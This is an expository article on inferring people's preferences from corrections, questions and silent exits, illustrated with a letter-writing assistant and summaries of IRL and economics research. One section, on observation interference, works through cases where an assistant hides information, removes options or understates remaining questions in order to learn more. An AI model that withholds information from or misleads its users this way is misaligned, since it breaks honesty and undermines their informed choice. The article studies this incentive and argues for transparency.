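| A cold letter, with a lot of effort | Reverses their preferences, then chooses like the first person |

Choosing the simplest explanation does not identify a person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and preferences by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program can take the simplest pair that fits, run its planner on its preferences to get the behaviour, and then use a few more instructions to turn that behaviour into the second, third or fourth row of the table. Those rows are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation, in any reasonable programming language. The last row needs little more than two minus signs added to the first, so simplicity cannot distinguish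 what a person wants from its exact opposite.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. This is a conjecture, and a reasonable objection is that the shortest description of someone's behaviour may itself consist of what they want and how they plan. The empty explanations would then contain the sensible one, so they would be no shorter. But this objection doesn't apply to the last row, which is still about as simple as the first.

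An assistant acts on the preferences it infers, so the choice between two sets of preferences can matter even when both predict the same behavior. The first and last rows of the table, for example, call for different letters. A critic might object that every scientific theory has some contrived twin that makes the same predictions, and that nobody gives up on simplicity for that reason. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories always predict the same thing, we can use either one to make predictions. That is not enough for an assistant, which also has to decide what to do.

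The last row has a counterpart in the two-condition calculation. The results βc = 1 and βG = 5 fit β = 0.5, c = 2 and G = 10. They fit β = −0.5, c = −2 and G = −10 equally well, and these values describe someone who enjoys effort, dislikes the finished letter and usually picks the option they like less. The noisy-rational model excludes this person by requiring β to be positive. For A, this very modest assumption is enough to settle the direction of the preference.

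Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they hope that a small number of them, with enough data, will settle the rest. They observe that people often agree about one another's preferences, which would be impossible unless people shared assumptions beyond a bias toward simple explanations. For example, the judges in Evans and colleagues' experiments gave similar explanations for a diner's walk.

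The hope seems justified for a narrow question such as how many rounds a letter is worth to A. It is harder to justify for the naive gym member, who wants to exercise when at home but to leave when at the gym. An assistant has to decide which wish to serve, and it could not settle this with a better psychological model of the person. People don't always agree on such matters. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

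### When uncertainty makes choices more revealing

Some decisions reveal much more about preferences than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies one-off choices between two options, such as whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The best rule is to treat when the probability of a heart attack exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad the doctor thinks it is to treat a healthy patient compared with missing an ill one. If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would treat the same patients, and no method could recover their thresholds. When the probabilities vary, the point at which a doctor starts to treat shows how that doctor weighs the two mistakes.

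Similarly, someone deciding whether to try one more round gains G − c if it succeeds and loses c if it fails, so they should try when the chance of success exceeds c/G. For A, that is 2/10, or 20%. If the assistant always succeeds or always fails, A behaves like anyone else who thinks the letter is worth more than one round. If the chance of success is sometimes below 20% and sometimes above it, the analyst can find the threshold and again conclude that G/c = 5.

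Laidlaw and Russell calculate how many decisions are enough. To estimate the threshold to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, the analyst needs

ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p is the density of cases near the threshold. If the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then 74 decisions locate A's threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, which puts G/c between 4 and about 6.7. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the analyst needs 738. The calculation assumes that A always makes the better choice and that the analyst knows the chances A faces.

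The result also holds for some imperfect decision-makers. Suppose a doctor considers only blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them. An analyst who knows this can recover the threshold exactly, given enough decisions, under the same kind of conditions as for a perfect doctor. An analyst who doesn't know which measurements the doctor ignores needs a further technical condition and many more decisions. But if the analyst knows only that the doctor's choices are close to the best possible, and not how they fall short, even unlimited data won't identify the threshold.

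### When mistakes make choices more revealing

The two-condition calculation gave an exact answer because A sometimes makes mistakes. If A always took the better option, A would quit with six rounds left and continue with three. The analyst would then learn only that the letter is worth between three and six rounds. When A makes mistakes, the analyst can tell how close the decision was from how often A makes each choice.

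Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, describes the same limitation for shoppers who always buy the best goods they can afford. Their purchases are evidence of how they rank the goods, but any utility function that preserves the ranking explains the purchases equally well. *Human irrationality* proves that in some decision problems, a perfectly rational person behaves the same way whatever they want, while a noisy-rational person's exact choice probabilities reveal their preferences completely.

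Systematic mistakes can also help reveal what a person wants. Suppose the three-round job application is worth either 10 or 7 to someone. A person who doesn't discount will start it in either case, since the effort comes to 6. With γ = 0.9, starting is worth 1.87 if the application is worth 10 and −0.32 if it is worth 7, so the person's choice reveals which it is. With γ = 0.5, the person declines in both cases, so the choice reveals nothing.

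*Human irrationality* reports a similar effect in a simulation of drivers merging into traffic. The observer knew how far ahead each driver planned and had to infer which of four preference functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences. Those who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The observer typically gave the true preference function a probability of 50% when drivers planned three steps ahead, 44% at five steps and 25% at seven, the same as guessing. In a separate set of small random problems, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested were, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality, given enough data.

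These gains depend on the observer modelling the mistakes correctly. When the observer in the simulations treated systematic biases as random noise, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, assuming the right bias at the wrong strength, or one form of short-sightedness in place of another, worked better than assuming noise.

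The person with γ = 0.9 who declines the job application must value it at less than about 7.4. If the true value is 7, an observer who ignores discounting will wrongly conclude that it is less than 6. One who assumes γ = 0.95 will also be wrong, but by less, concluding that it is less than 6.7. One who assumes γ = 0.8 will conclude that it is less than 9.5, which is correct but less precise.

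## Gathering evidence before the person leaves

An assistant that can't tell why someone left without comment can try to learn more before the person leaves. It could ask whether the letter should be warmer, or show two openings and let the person pick one. But every question takes effort to answer, and the person may leave if the assistant asks too many.

### When a question is worth its cost

In active preference learning, a system chooses its own questions, usually by showing two options and asking which is better. It rates each question by information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the person's preferences. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) subtracts a cost:

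net value of a question = information gain − cost

The system asks the question with the highest net value and stops when that value falls below zero. The paper proves that this is the right stopping point for a robot that chooses questions by information gain. The cost can represent the time an answer takes, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to understand.

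*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested the rule on simulated users in four environments. The experimenters assigned a lower cost to comparisons whose two options differed mainly in one feature, because people may find these easier to interpret. In all four environments, the rule ended the questions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. But the experimenters had first tuned the cost on 100 simulated users so that the questions would end about when learning levelled off. The test therefore shows that the rule works once someone has set a sensible cost, which is the difficult part with real people.

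Information gain also ignores how much an answer matters. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, which trains assistants to ask about missing details, values a question by its effect on the result:

value of a question = expected worth of the best result after the answer − expected worth of the best result now

Suppose the assistant thinks the person is equally likely to want a warm letter or a formal one, and the right tone is worth 6 more than the wrong one. A guess is right half the time, so a clear answer about tone is worth 3. The assistant is just as unsure whether the letter should be long or short, but the right length is worth only 2 more than the wrong one, so a clear answer about length is worth 1. Both answers provide the same amount of information, but the one about tone is worth three times as much to the person.

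### Counting the chance that the person leaves

If each question takes 0.5 units of effort, both are worth asking, and the order makes no difference. That changes if a question may drive the person away. Let V be the value of the answer, e the effort of dealing with the question, q the chance that the question makes the person leave, and R what the rest of the conversation would still be worth. The assistant should ask if

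(1 − q)V − e > qR

The left side is the expected net benefit of this question, and the right side is the expected loss of everything that would have come after it. The person spends e even if they then leave.

Suppose q is 20% and the assistant revises the draft after each answer, so that anyone who leaves keeps the improvements made so far.

| Plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Ask about tone only | 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.90 |
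| Ask about tone, then length | 0.8 × (3 + 0.3) − 0.5 = 2.14 |
| Ask about length, then tone | 0.8 × (1 + 1.9) − 0.5 = 1.82 |

The 0.3 in the second row is the value of asking about length last, 0.8 × 1 − 0.5. Asking about length first adds the same 0.3 but risks losing the tone question, an expected loss of 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38. Because this loss is larger than the gain, the length question is worth asking second but not first.

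If the assistant revises only at the end, a person who leaves before then gets nothing. Once the assistant knows the right tone, writing the letter immediately is worth 3, while asking about length first is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.7. Giving people a usable draft early makes more questions worthwhile, because those who leave still have the draft.

Treating q as constant is a simplification. If a clumsy question discourages the person as much as the misunderstood request did in the earlier example, q rises from 27% to 73%. The question about tone, if asked last, would then be worth 0.31 instead of 1.69.

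### Learning someone's tolerance without losing them

In *Learning with Abandonment*, Schmit and Johari study a platform that doesn't know how much each user will tolerate. For example, an assistant might write a letter for the same person every week and choose how many questions to ask. More questions produce a better letter, but the person has a limit and leaves forever if the assistant exceeds it. The assistant knows how limits vary across people but not this person's limit.

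Schmit and Johari prove that the best policy is to ask the same number of questions every time, rather than start with a few and ask more as long as the person stays. Suppose a plan asks three questions in the first week and five each week after that. If the person stays after the first week, the assistant learns only that their limit is at least three. The plan continues only if the person stays, so learning this doesn't change any later decision, and the assistant might as well start with five.

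For example, suppose a letter's value equals the number of questions, limits are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and each week counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Always asking five questions keeps half the people and is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 in the first week and 25 in total. Asking three and then five is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.9 × 25 = 24.6. In general, the best number x maximises

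r(x) × (1 − F(x))

where r(x) is the benefit of asking x questions and F(x) is the share of people with a limit below x. The discount factor makes no difference.

A person's limit may also vary from week to week, depending on how busy they are. If the assistant faces a new random limit each week, the best constant number maximises

r(x)(1 − F(x)) / [1 − γ(1 − F(x))]

which gives about 2.4 questions in this example. The assistant should ask fewer because even someone who tolerated five questions last week may leave this week.

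The best policy changes when people give a warning before they leave. In Schmit and Johari's second model, a person may stay after the platform exceeds their limit, and the platform can tell that it went too far. It then does best to search for the limit, raising its demands after a success and lowering them after a warning. But it stops before it finds the exact limit, because further precision is eventually not worth the risk. In one example, where half of the people pushed past their limit stay, the platform never gets close to asking nine questions out of ten, even of someone who would accept that many. It stops short even when nobody ever leaves, because each attempt that exceeds the limit earns nothing.

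A "skip" button could let the person signal, before leaving, that the assistant is asking too much. Without one, the assistant learns this only after the person has left.

Gradual increases may still help a platform learn about its users as a group. In a simulation with 2,000 users, one strategy used the exact limits of about 110 people to choose a constant policy for everyone else. Its total shortfall from the best possible result was 37.2, compared with 61.1 for the better of two methods that never varied their demands on any one person. This strategy had an advantage because it was given the exact limits and the benefit function. In practice, a platform would have to find those limits by increasing its demands on each of the 110 people until they left, which would harm the first users to benefit later ones.

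The limits in this model do not depend on how much effort the person expects to make later. A person tolerates five questions equally well whether they are the last five or the first five of fifty.

### Assistants trained with impatient users

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to recover details that the researchers had removed from descriptions of pictures. One version practised with simulated users who answered every question. Another practised with impatient users, who answered at most p questions, where

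P(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^1.5

and B is the number of questions the assistant may ask. If B is 4, one user in eight answers only one question, and 35% answer all four. The simulation draws p before the conversation starts, so neither a good question nor the prospect of a long conversation affects how long the user stays. The chance of leaving simply rises with each question, although a real person may become more willing to continue as the end gets closer.

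With patient test users, the untrained model recovered 28% of the missing details, the version trained with patient users 78%, and the version trained with impatient users 76%. Training with impatient users did not help with impatient test users either, where the version trained with patient users recovered 69% and the other trained version 66%. This may be because the reward counted every missing detail equally, so the assistant had little to gain from asking the most important question first. Both trained versions also recovered less when they could decide how many questions to ask, which they had not practised, because they tended to stop too soon.

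The researchers then compared the untrained model with one trained on patient users in a study of 76 people. Participants described a picture and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions on average instead of 4.9, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and got images closer to the target. But the questions and answers were longer, so the whole conversation averaged 267 words instead of 195.

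The researchers suggest that people stopped once they felt they had communicated enough, which would mean that patience depends on the expected value of continuing. The better images fit this explanation, but the longer questions may also have discouraged some people, and the number of answers alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Limiting the number of questions

A designer can also cap the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested caps in *Ask Less, Ask Better* on eight language models that handled customer service and shopping tasks for simulated users. The cap applied only to optional questions, so identity checks, for example, did not count. Each optional question used 1 unit of attention, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if the model could have done without it. Another language model judged how hard each question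 was to read and how necessary it was.

| Maximum questions | Reduction in attention cost | Reward lost, in points out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Without a cap, the agents earned 49.4 points, but they earned much of that without asking anything, so the loss from a cap looks misleadingly small when compared with total reward. Questions beyond the third still added about 1.8 points per unit of attention. A cap of three is therefore better than no cap only for users who would give up more than about 2 points to save a unit of attention.

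Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the question-cost rule in which the agent asks only if its estimate of the information gain exceeds a threshold. This did not reduce attention cost, and it lowered the reward to 47.4 points. In a follow-up with three models, they applied the same cap with and without the rule. With the rule, the agents chose less valuable questions and earned 4.6 fewer points at equal cost. The rule depends on a good estimate of the answer's value, which these agents apparently lacked. It worked better to add a step in which the agent checked each question against a record of what the user had already said. This reduced attention cost by another 13% with little loss of reward.

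To find out what feels tiring, two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations. In half of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. The annotators judged the one with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time, leaving out ties. The value of the questions alone predicted their judgement 74% of the time, while the length of the questions predicted it only 57% of the time, little better than chance. When one conversation had more questions, the annotators nearly always found its questions more burdensome, but they found that conversation more tiring overall only 63% of the time.

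These results suggest that pointless questions are more tiring than long ones. But the annotators were reading other people's conversations and did not have to decide whether to continue. The simulated users didn't either, because the budget limits the agent and the users cannot run out of patience.

### Patience and goals that change together

In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, the simulated users have limited patience, which only decreases. Each question uses up the same amount of it, whether the question brings the questioning closer to an end or suggests that ten more will follow. Users with different personalities start with different amounts of patience, and once too little is left for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows.

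Users' goals can also change without their saying so, sometimes because a question makes them reconsider. An answer about tone may be out of date three questions later, so an analyst who combines all the answers may describe a preference the person no longer has.

In all three of the benchmark's settings, the best method of asking questions completed more tasks than an agent that never asked: 58% compared with 53% in online shopping, 72% with 50% in retail customer service, and 59% with 47% for airlines. But one method that asked questions completed only 46% of the shopping tasks. Another learned nearly half of the users' hidden requirements and completed 53%, while a simpler method learned about a third and completed 55%. An assistant can evidently use up the user's patience gathering information that it doesn't use well.

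### Measuring and changing expected effort

None of these simulated users leaves because the remaining work looks too long. To detect discouragement in real people, a designer has to measure or change how much effort they expect, because exits alone don't show whether a person was discouraged or indifferent.

A progress estimate can do both. For example, the assistant might say it needs two more answers to finish the letter. To create the variation the analyst needs, the designer could randomly assign people to a version that asks two questions per letter or one that asks four, and tell each group the true number. False estimates would also create variation, but people would soon stop believing them, and the analyst would no longer know how many questions people expected. If the number of rounds is uncertain, the assistant should give a range, because the decision to stay or leave depends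 on the spread as well as the average.

The assistant can also ask how many more rounds the person expects. This measures n directly, but answering takes effort and draws attention to the work ahead. The designer could ask only a small random group and check whether that group leaves more often than everyone else.

When someone closes the window, they could click once to say why, with options such as "good enough" (satisfaction), "not important" (indifference) and "would take too long" (discouragement). But the people who click may not be typical. If 50 satisfied people and 50 discouraged people leave, and 40% of the satisfied but only 10% of the discouraged click, the responses will come from 20 satisfied people and 5 discouraged ones. Asking some people the same question in the middle of a conversation, before the most discouraged have left, helps.

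### Easier ways to answer

Some forms of feedback take much less effort than others. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that can ask for approval, a correction, a ranking or a demonstration, or watch where the person looks. It chooses a form by weighing how much it has learned from that form before, how much effort the form takes and how likely the person is to respond. It also favours forms it has rarely received. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that the chance of a response stays the same over time, so the method does not account for people who get tired or expect a long session.

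Choosing between two options is usually easy, but as Bıyık notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), each comparison provides little information, so it matters how the options differ. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu have a robot identify which features of a task the person's earlier demonstrations left unclear. The robot then shows two options that differ in those features and tells the person to focus on them. In simulations, targeting the unclear features improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, targeting those features and telling people to focus on them each improved the inferred preferences, and doing both worked better than either alone.

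A letter-writing assistant could similarly say that it is unsure how warm to be and show two openings that differ mainly in warmth. Merker and colleagues assume that people then ignore any other differences. If the warmer opening is also shorter and the person chooses it for that reason, the assistant will draw the wrong conclusion about tone.

### When an assistant hides information to learn more

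An assistant that is trying to learn may have a reason to keep information from the person, even if it shares the person's goals. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study assistance games in which neither side sees everything. They define observation interference as an action that gives the person less information than another available, otherwise equivalent action.

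Suppose an assistant has a warm draft and a formal draft of today's letter and will write ten more letters for the same person. It thinks the person is equally likely to prefer either tone, and using the preferred tone adds 1 to a letter's value. The assistant also knows that today's recipient dislikes formal letters, which subtracts 3 from the value of sending the formal draft. If it mentions this, the person chooses the warm draft whatever their taste, so the assistant learns nothing. If it keeps quiet, a person who thinks only about today's letter chooses the tone they like. Half the time they choose the formal draft, which leaves them 2 worse off than the warm draft would, for an average loss of 1. But the assistant then gets the tone right in all ten later letters instead of half of them, a gain of 5, so hiding the information leaves the person 4 better off on average.

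Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant has no incentive to hide information to learn a person's preferences if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant what they prefer. In this example, asking a direct question that takes 0.5 units of effort is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, which is more than hiding the information is worth. However, their theorem assumes that communication doesn't reduce the payoff. If the effort of the question and the risk of losing the person together reduce it by more than 1, hiding the information is again the better choice by this calculation. Impatience can therefore restore the incentive to hide information even when the person can communicate.

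They also find a separate incentive when the person follows the noisy-rational model. If complete information would lead the person to make more mistakes, the assistant may hide some of it to make the decision easier.

Their paper is about hidden information, but removing options could serve the same purpose. If everyone is content with a neutral draft, an assistant could learn more by offering only a very warm one and a very formal one. Rewarding a system for getting answers also gives it an incentive to understate how many questions remain. Designers should therefore keep acceptable options and the exit available, and weigh the value of what the person loses against the benefit of asking a question.

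People should know why the assistant is asking questions, roughly how many remain, and that they can skip any of them. They should also know if the assistant sometimes withholds information to learn about them. Emmons and colleagues show that people who know the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world when it hides some information from them. They will be less certain, but they won't be systematically misled.

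A harder decision is whether to tell people what the assistant will conclude if they leave. Someone who knows that a silent exit counts as approval may stay to complain, which helps the assistant but takes effort they would rather avoid. People may also start leaving or staying to influence what the assistant learns. The designer could promise to draw no conclusions from silent exits. That would remove this motive if people believed it, but the assistant would lose the evidence those exits provide.

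## Fitting preferences to imperfect and broken-off interactions

An analyst with a log of corrections and exits, and some idea of how many rounds people expected, can now estimate what those people wanted. Some ambiguities will remain no matter how much data the analyst collects, but the estimate can use everything a person did, including each decision to stay.

### The estimation procedure

The analyst works through a list of candidate explanations and does the following for each one:

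1. Propose how much the finished letter is worth (G), how much effort a round takes (c), how many rounds the person expects at first (n), how a good or bad draft changes that number, and how noisy the person's choices are (β).
2. Solve this imagined person's planning problem by working backwards through the stopping equation, which gives the value of going on and of stopping at each point.
3. Turn the values into probabilities with the noisy-rational formula, and multiply together the probabilities of everything the real person did.
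4. Multiply the result by the probability that the candidate had beforehand.

After the last candidate, the analyst divides each result by the total so that they add up to 1.

The product in step 3 is the likelihood. For a person who makes T corrections and then quits, it is

P(log | candidate) = (s₁ × a₁) × (s₂ × a₂) × … × (s_T × a_T) × (1 − s_{T+1})

Here s₁ is the probability that the person continues at the first decision, and a₁ is the probability that, if they continue, they request the correction they actually requested. The a terms help show whether the person cares about tone or length, and the s terms help show whether they care enough to keep working.

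Suppose someone makes one correction, the assistant misunderstands it, and the person leaves. The analyst knows that c = 2 and β = 0.5 and that the person first expected four rounds. The analyst doesn't know whether the letter is worth 10 or 4, or whether the person expected six more rounds after the failure or just the three left from the original four. The four combinations start out equally likely. The example uses the shortcut G − cn for the value of going on.

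| G | Rounds expected after the failure | Chance of correcting once | Chance of then quitting | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 64.7% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 14.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 10.6% |

The probability that the letter is worth 10 rises from 50% to about 75%. An analyst who looked only at the exit would have lowered it to 33%. The estimates differ because someone who values the letter at 4 and expects four rounds would rarely have started.

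If the person learns as they go, the analyst also has to update the simulated person's beliefs after every draft. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an algorithm for this that keeps a separate simulated learner for each candidate preference function. After each demonstration, the algorithm calculates the reward each learner would have received, updates that learner's beliefs, and then computes the probability of the next demonstration.

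When there are only a few candidate preference functions, the analyst can check them all. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* used 1,000 and computed the probability of each. It also included people who stop a robot partway along a planned path, and treated the stop as a single choice among all the possible stopping points. That is simpler than multiplying probabilities round by round, but it assumes that the person can see the whole plan, which isn't true of a letter writer, who can't see the drafts that would have come next.

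### What the calculation costs

An analyst who only wants to predict exits could fit exit rates to past exits, which is less work than solving a planning problem for every candidate, but those rates may not apply once the assistant changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Danish car taxes, which have varied too little for economists to learn the effect of a large cut from past data. Economists instead estimated what car owners want and simulated their choices under other taxes. An analyst could similarly estimate G and c, then predict how many people would stay if the assistant needed half as many rounds.

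The amount of computation depends on how many situations the model distinguishes. If it tracks the quality of the draft, the rounds completed and the rounds still expected, with ten levels each, there are 1,000 situations. By Rawat and Rust's formulas, one pass through the Bellman equation with two actions then takes about 2 million operations. Adding another measure with ten levels multiplies the operations per pass by a hundred. The letter problem needs much less computation, because a task with a fixed last round needs only one backward pass and each situation in it usually leads to few others.

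If the interaction has no last round, the analyst has to repeat the pass until the values settle, which is slow when the person being modeled is patient. Cutting the error to a hundredth of its initial size takes about 44 passes with γ = 0.9 and 458 with γ = 0.99.

A neural network can approximate the values instead, but a uniform error in them matters more when the person can quit. With γ = 0.99, values that are all 10 too high violate the Bellman equation by only 0.1. Rawat and Rust point out that such an error is harmless when it raises every option equally. But the value of quitting is fixed, so continuing would look almost 10 better than it is.

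One of the two well-known ways economists fit these models is the nested fixed-point method, associated with Rust's work in the 1980s. It searches for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, solving the planning problem again at each step. This usually takes far fewer solutions than a full grid of candidates, but it returns one best estimate rather than a probability for every explanation, so it is easier to miss a very different explanation that fits equally well.

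The conditional-choice-probability method avoids most of this work. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) credits Hotz and Miller (1993) with showing that people's choice probabilities determine the differences in value between their options. The analyst can therefore estimate those differences from the logged choices instead of computing them from a plan.

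Suppose a task takes two rounds, each certain to succeed, and pays only at the end. The log shows that 58% of people go on with two rounds left and 73% go on with one left. In the economists' version of the model, people always choose the best option, and their choices look random only because they see things that the analyst doesn't, such as a phone call that makes stopping more attractive. If stopping is worth 0, the value of being in a situation is then −ln(P(stop))/β, so situations that people rarely leave are worth more. This gives

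ln(0.58/0.42) = −ln(0.27) − βc

or roughly 0.31 = 1.31 − βc, so βc = 1. With one round left, β(G − c) = ln(0.73/0.27) = 1, so βG = 2. The finished task is worth two rounds of effort, and the analyst has not solved a planning problem.

| | Bayesian inverse planning | Nested fixed point | Conditional choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning problems to solve | One per candidate | One per step of the search | None in the simplest cases |
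| Result | A probability for every candidate | The best-fitting parameters | The best-fitting parameters |
| Usual human model | Any that the analyst can simulate | Optimal planning, with influences the analyst can't see | The same |
| Main requirement | A manageable list of candidates and a prior | A search that finds the best fit | Enough data on what people do in each situation |

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) applies the shortcut to IRL. The shortcut is hard to use when part of the situation is hidden. For example, if the log doesn't record how many rounds people expect, an analyst can't count how often they stay when they expect six, however large the sample. *A Data-Driven State Aggregation Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2023) reduces the work by merging situations, and cautions that IRL methods that solve the planning problem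 approximately need large samples to do well.

Such methods can work on very large datasets. Rawat and Rust describe a model of travellers' route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. For a few thousand letters in which expectations are the main unknown, full Bayesian inference over a short list of candidates is better.

### When the people who care least have left

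So far the analyst has used the whole log. Often the most informative data come only from people who stay, because only they make a second correction or answer a question about it. These people may want different things from those who leave.

Suppose 1,000 people each have an unsatisfactory draft. Half value the finished letter at 10 and half at 4, so the average is 7. All expect three rounds, with c = 2 and β = 0.5. Those who continue then tell the assistant how much the letter is worth to them.

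| | G = 10 | G = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of staying | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| People who stay | 440 | 134 |
| Weight (1 ÷ chance of staying) | 1.14 | 3.72 |
| Weighted number | 500 | 500 |

The people who stay value the letter at 8.6 on average, so a designer who used this figure would overestimate how much work the typical user thinks a letter deserves. The gap widens as the exchange goes on. If the number of remaining rounds falls by one each time, the people who make a second correction value the letter at 9.2 on average.

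Statisticians adjust for this by weighting each person who stayed by the inverse of their chance of staying. Each person with G = 4 who stayed then counts as 3.72 people who started, and the weighted average is 7 again. For a second correction, the weight is the inverse of the chance of staying both times, about 1.2 for people with G = 10 and 7.4 for people with G = 4.

The analyst can estimate those chances if the log records what each person is writing. Suppose everyone with G = 10 is writing a job application and everyone with G = 4 is writing a thank-you note. The analyst can then see from the log that 440 of the 500 applicants and 134 of the 500 note writers stayed. This works for any feature recorded before people leave, as long as those who leave and those who stay are otherwise alike. If the keenest applicants are also the most likely to stay, the weighted average will still be too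 high.

Weighting can't correct for a group in which nobody stays. If everyone with G = 4 left, the weighted average would be 10 whatever the weights. A very small chance of staying is nearly as bad, because the estimate then depends heavily on how many people happen to stay. With a chance of 1%, we would expect five of the 500 people with G = 4 to stay, and each would be counted as 100 people. The estimate would be 7.75 if three stayed and 6.5 if seven did.

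A wrong model of staying can make the estimate worse than no correction. Suppose the people with G = 10 expect six rounds, as Person A did, so both groups stay 27% of the time. The plain average of those who stay is then 7, which is correct. An analyst who believes everyone expects three rounds will give too little weight to the people with G = 10 and estimate 5.4.

The analyst can also include the people who left in the likelihood, which makes weights unnecessary. In the original example, 57.5% of all users stay. If the analyst knows that G is either 10 or 4 and has the right model, the share x who value the letter at 10 must satisfy 0.88x + 0.27(1 − x) = 0.575, so x is one half. This approach depends on the same human model, so an error about expected rounds will distort it too.

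### When the system ends the exchange

A log may also end because the server crashed or the service reached its limit on rounds. The person then made no final decision, so the analyst should leave the last factor, 1 − s_{T+1}, out of the likelihood. In the example of the misunderstood correction, the probability that the letter was worth 10 would be 86% if the server crashed right after the first draft, compared with 75% if the person chose to quit then.

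Dropping the last factor is enough only if the interruption was unrelated to what the person wanted. If the service cuts off long conversations, and people who care more have longer conversations, the analyst knows less about the people who care most. If users know the service allows only three rounds, someone who expects to need four may leave at once. That exit is a real choice, and the planning problem should include the limit.

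When the log doesn't show whether the person or the system ended the exchange, the analyst can allow for both. If the system ends a fraction q of exchanges at each point, and the person otherwise goes on with probability s, the chance that an exchange ends there is q + (1 − q)(1 − s). The analyst may be able to estimate q from the service's error records.

### Corrections that only improve the draft

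IRL usually assumes that a demonstration is close to what the person would most want, but a corrected letter seldom is. Someone may make the greeting warmer and leave the other paragraphs stiff because they don't want to rewrite the whole letter.

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) requires much less. In its model, the system proposes something, such as a page of search results, and the user returns a somewhat better version. The theory requires this correction to close at least a fraction α of the gap in value between the proposal and the best possible option, and it counts any shortfall as a violation, ξ. Suppose a draft letter is worth 4 to the person, the corrected draft is worth 6, and the best possible letter is worth 14. The correction closes 2 of the 10 points, which meets the requirement with α = 0.2.

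The algorithm describes each letter by features such as warmth and length, and gives each feature a weight. It proposes the letter with the highest weighted score, then updates:

new weights = old weights + features of the corrected letter − features of the proposed letter

If the person raises warmth from 2 to 3 and leaves the length unchanged, the algorithm raises the weight on warmth by 1. It doesn't require α or the value of any letter.

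Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that, after T letters, the average shortfall from the best possible letter is at most

(average ξ)/α + K/(α√T)

where K depends on the size of the features and of the person's true weights. If every correction closes at least the fraction α, the first term is zero and four times as many letters halve the bound. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general.

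They tested the idea on data from 16 students who answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the page and compared the new order with rankings by five human judges. The new order was better for about 60% of queries, worse for about 10%, and no different for the rest. This held even for students who had unknowingly received Google's results in reverse order.

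When a person quits silently, they return the draft unchanged, so the algorithm doesn't update. It therefore doesn't treat discouragement as approval, but it doesn't learn from it either. By the definition of ξ, each such exit adds the full gap between that draft and the best one to the bound. If half of all letters end this way, with drafts 6 points short of the best, the theorem's bound on the average shortfall can't fall below 3, however many letters there are.

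### People who have few alternatives

A poor demonstration may be the best a person can manage. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee but can't avoid spilling three quarters of it. If the robot assumes the person could have kept the cup upright, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee, but if it compares the demonstration only with clumsier movements, it concludes that they were trying not to spill it.

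The difference lies in the set of alternatives in the noisy-rational formula. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot can become certain of the wrong preference function if it includes too many alternatives, and that in the worst case it learns nothing if it includes too few. The proof assumes that the person always picks the best option they have, but their method drops this assumption. It builds the set from the person's own demonstrations and similar or simpler variations. In their simulations and user study, it inferred people's aims better than methods that assumed people were more capable.

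Waiting for people to reveal their alternatives would take too long. If a person could tilt the cup or flip it over, and β = 5, the robot would have at most a 29% chance of seeing the cup flipped in 50 demonstrations.

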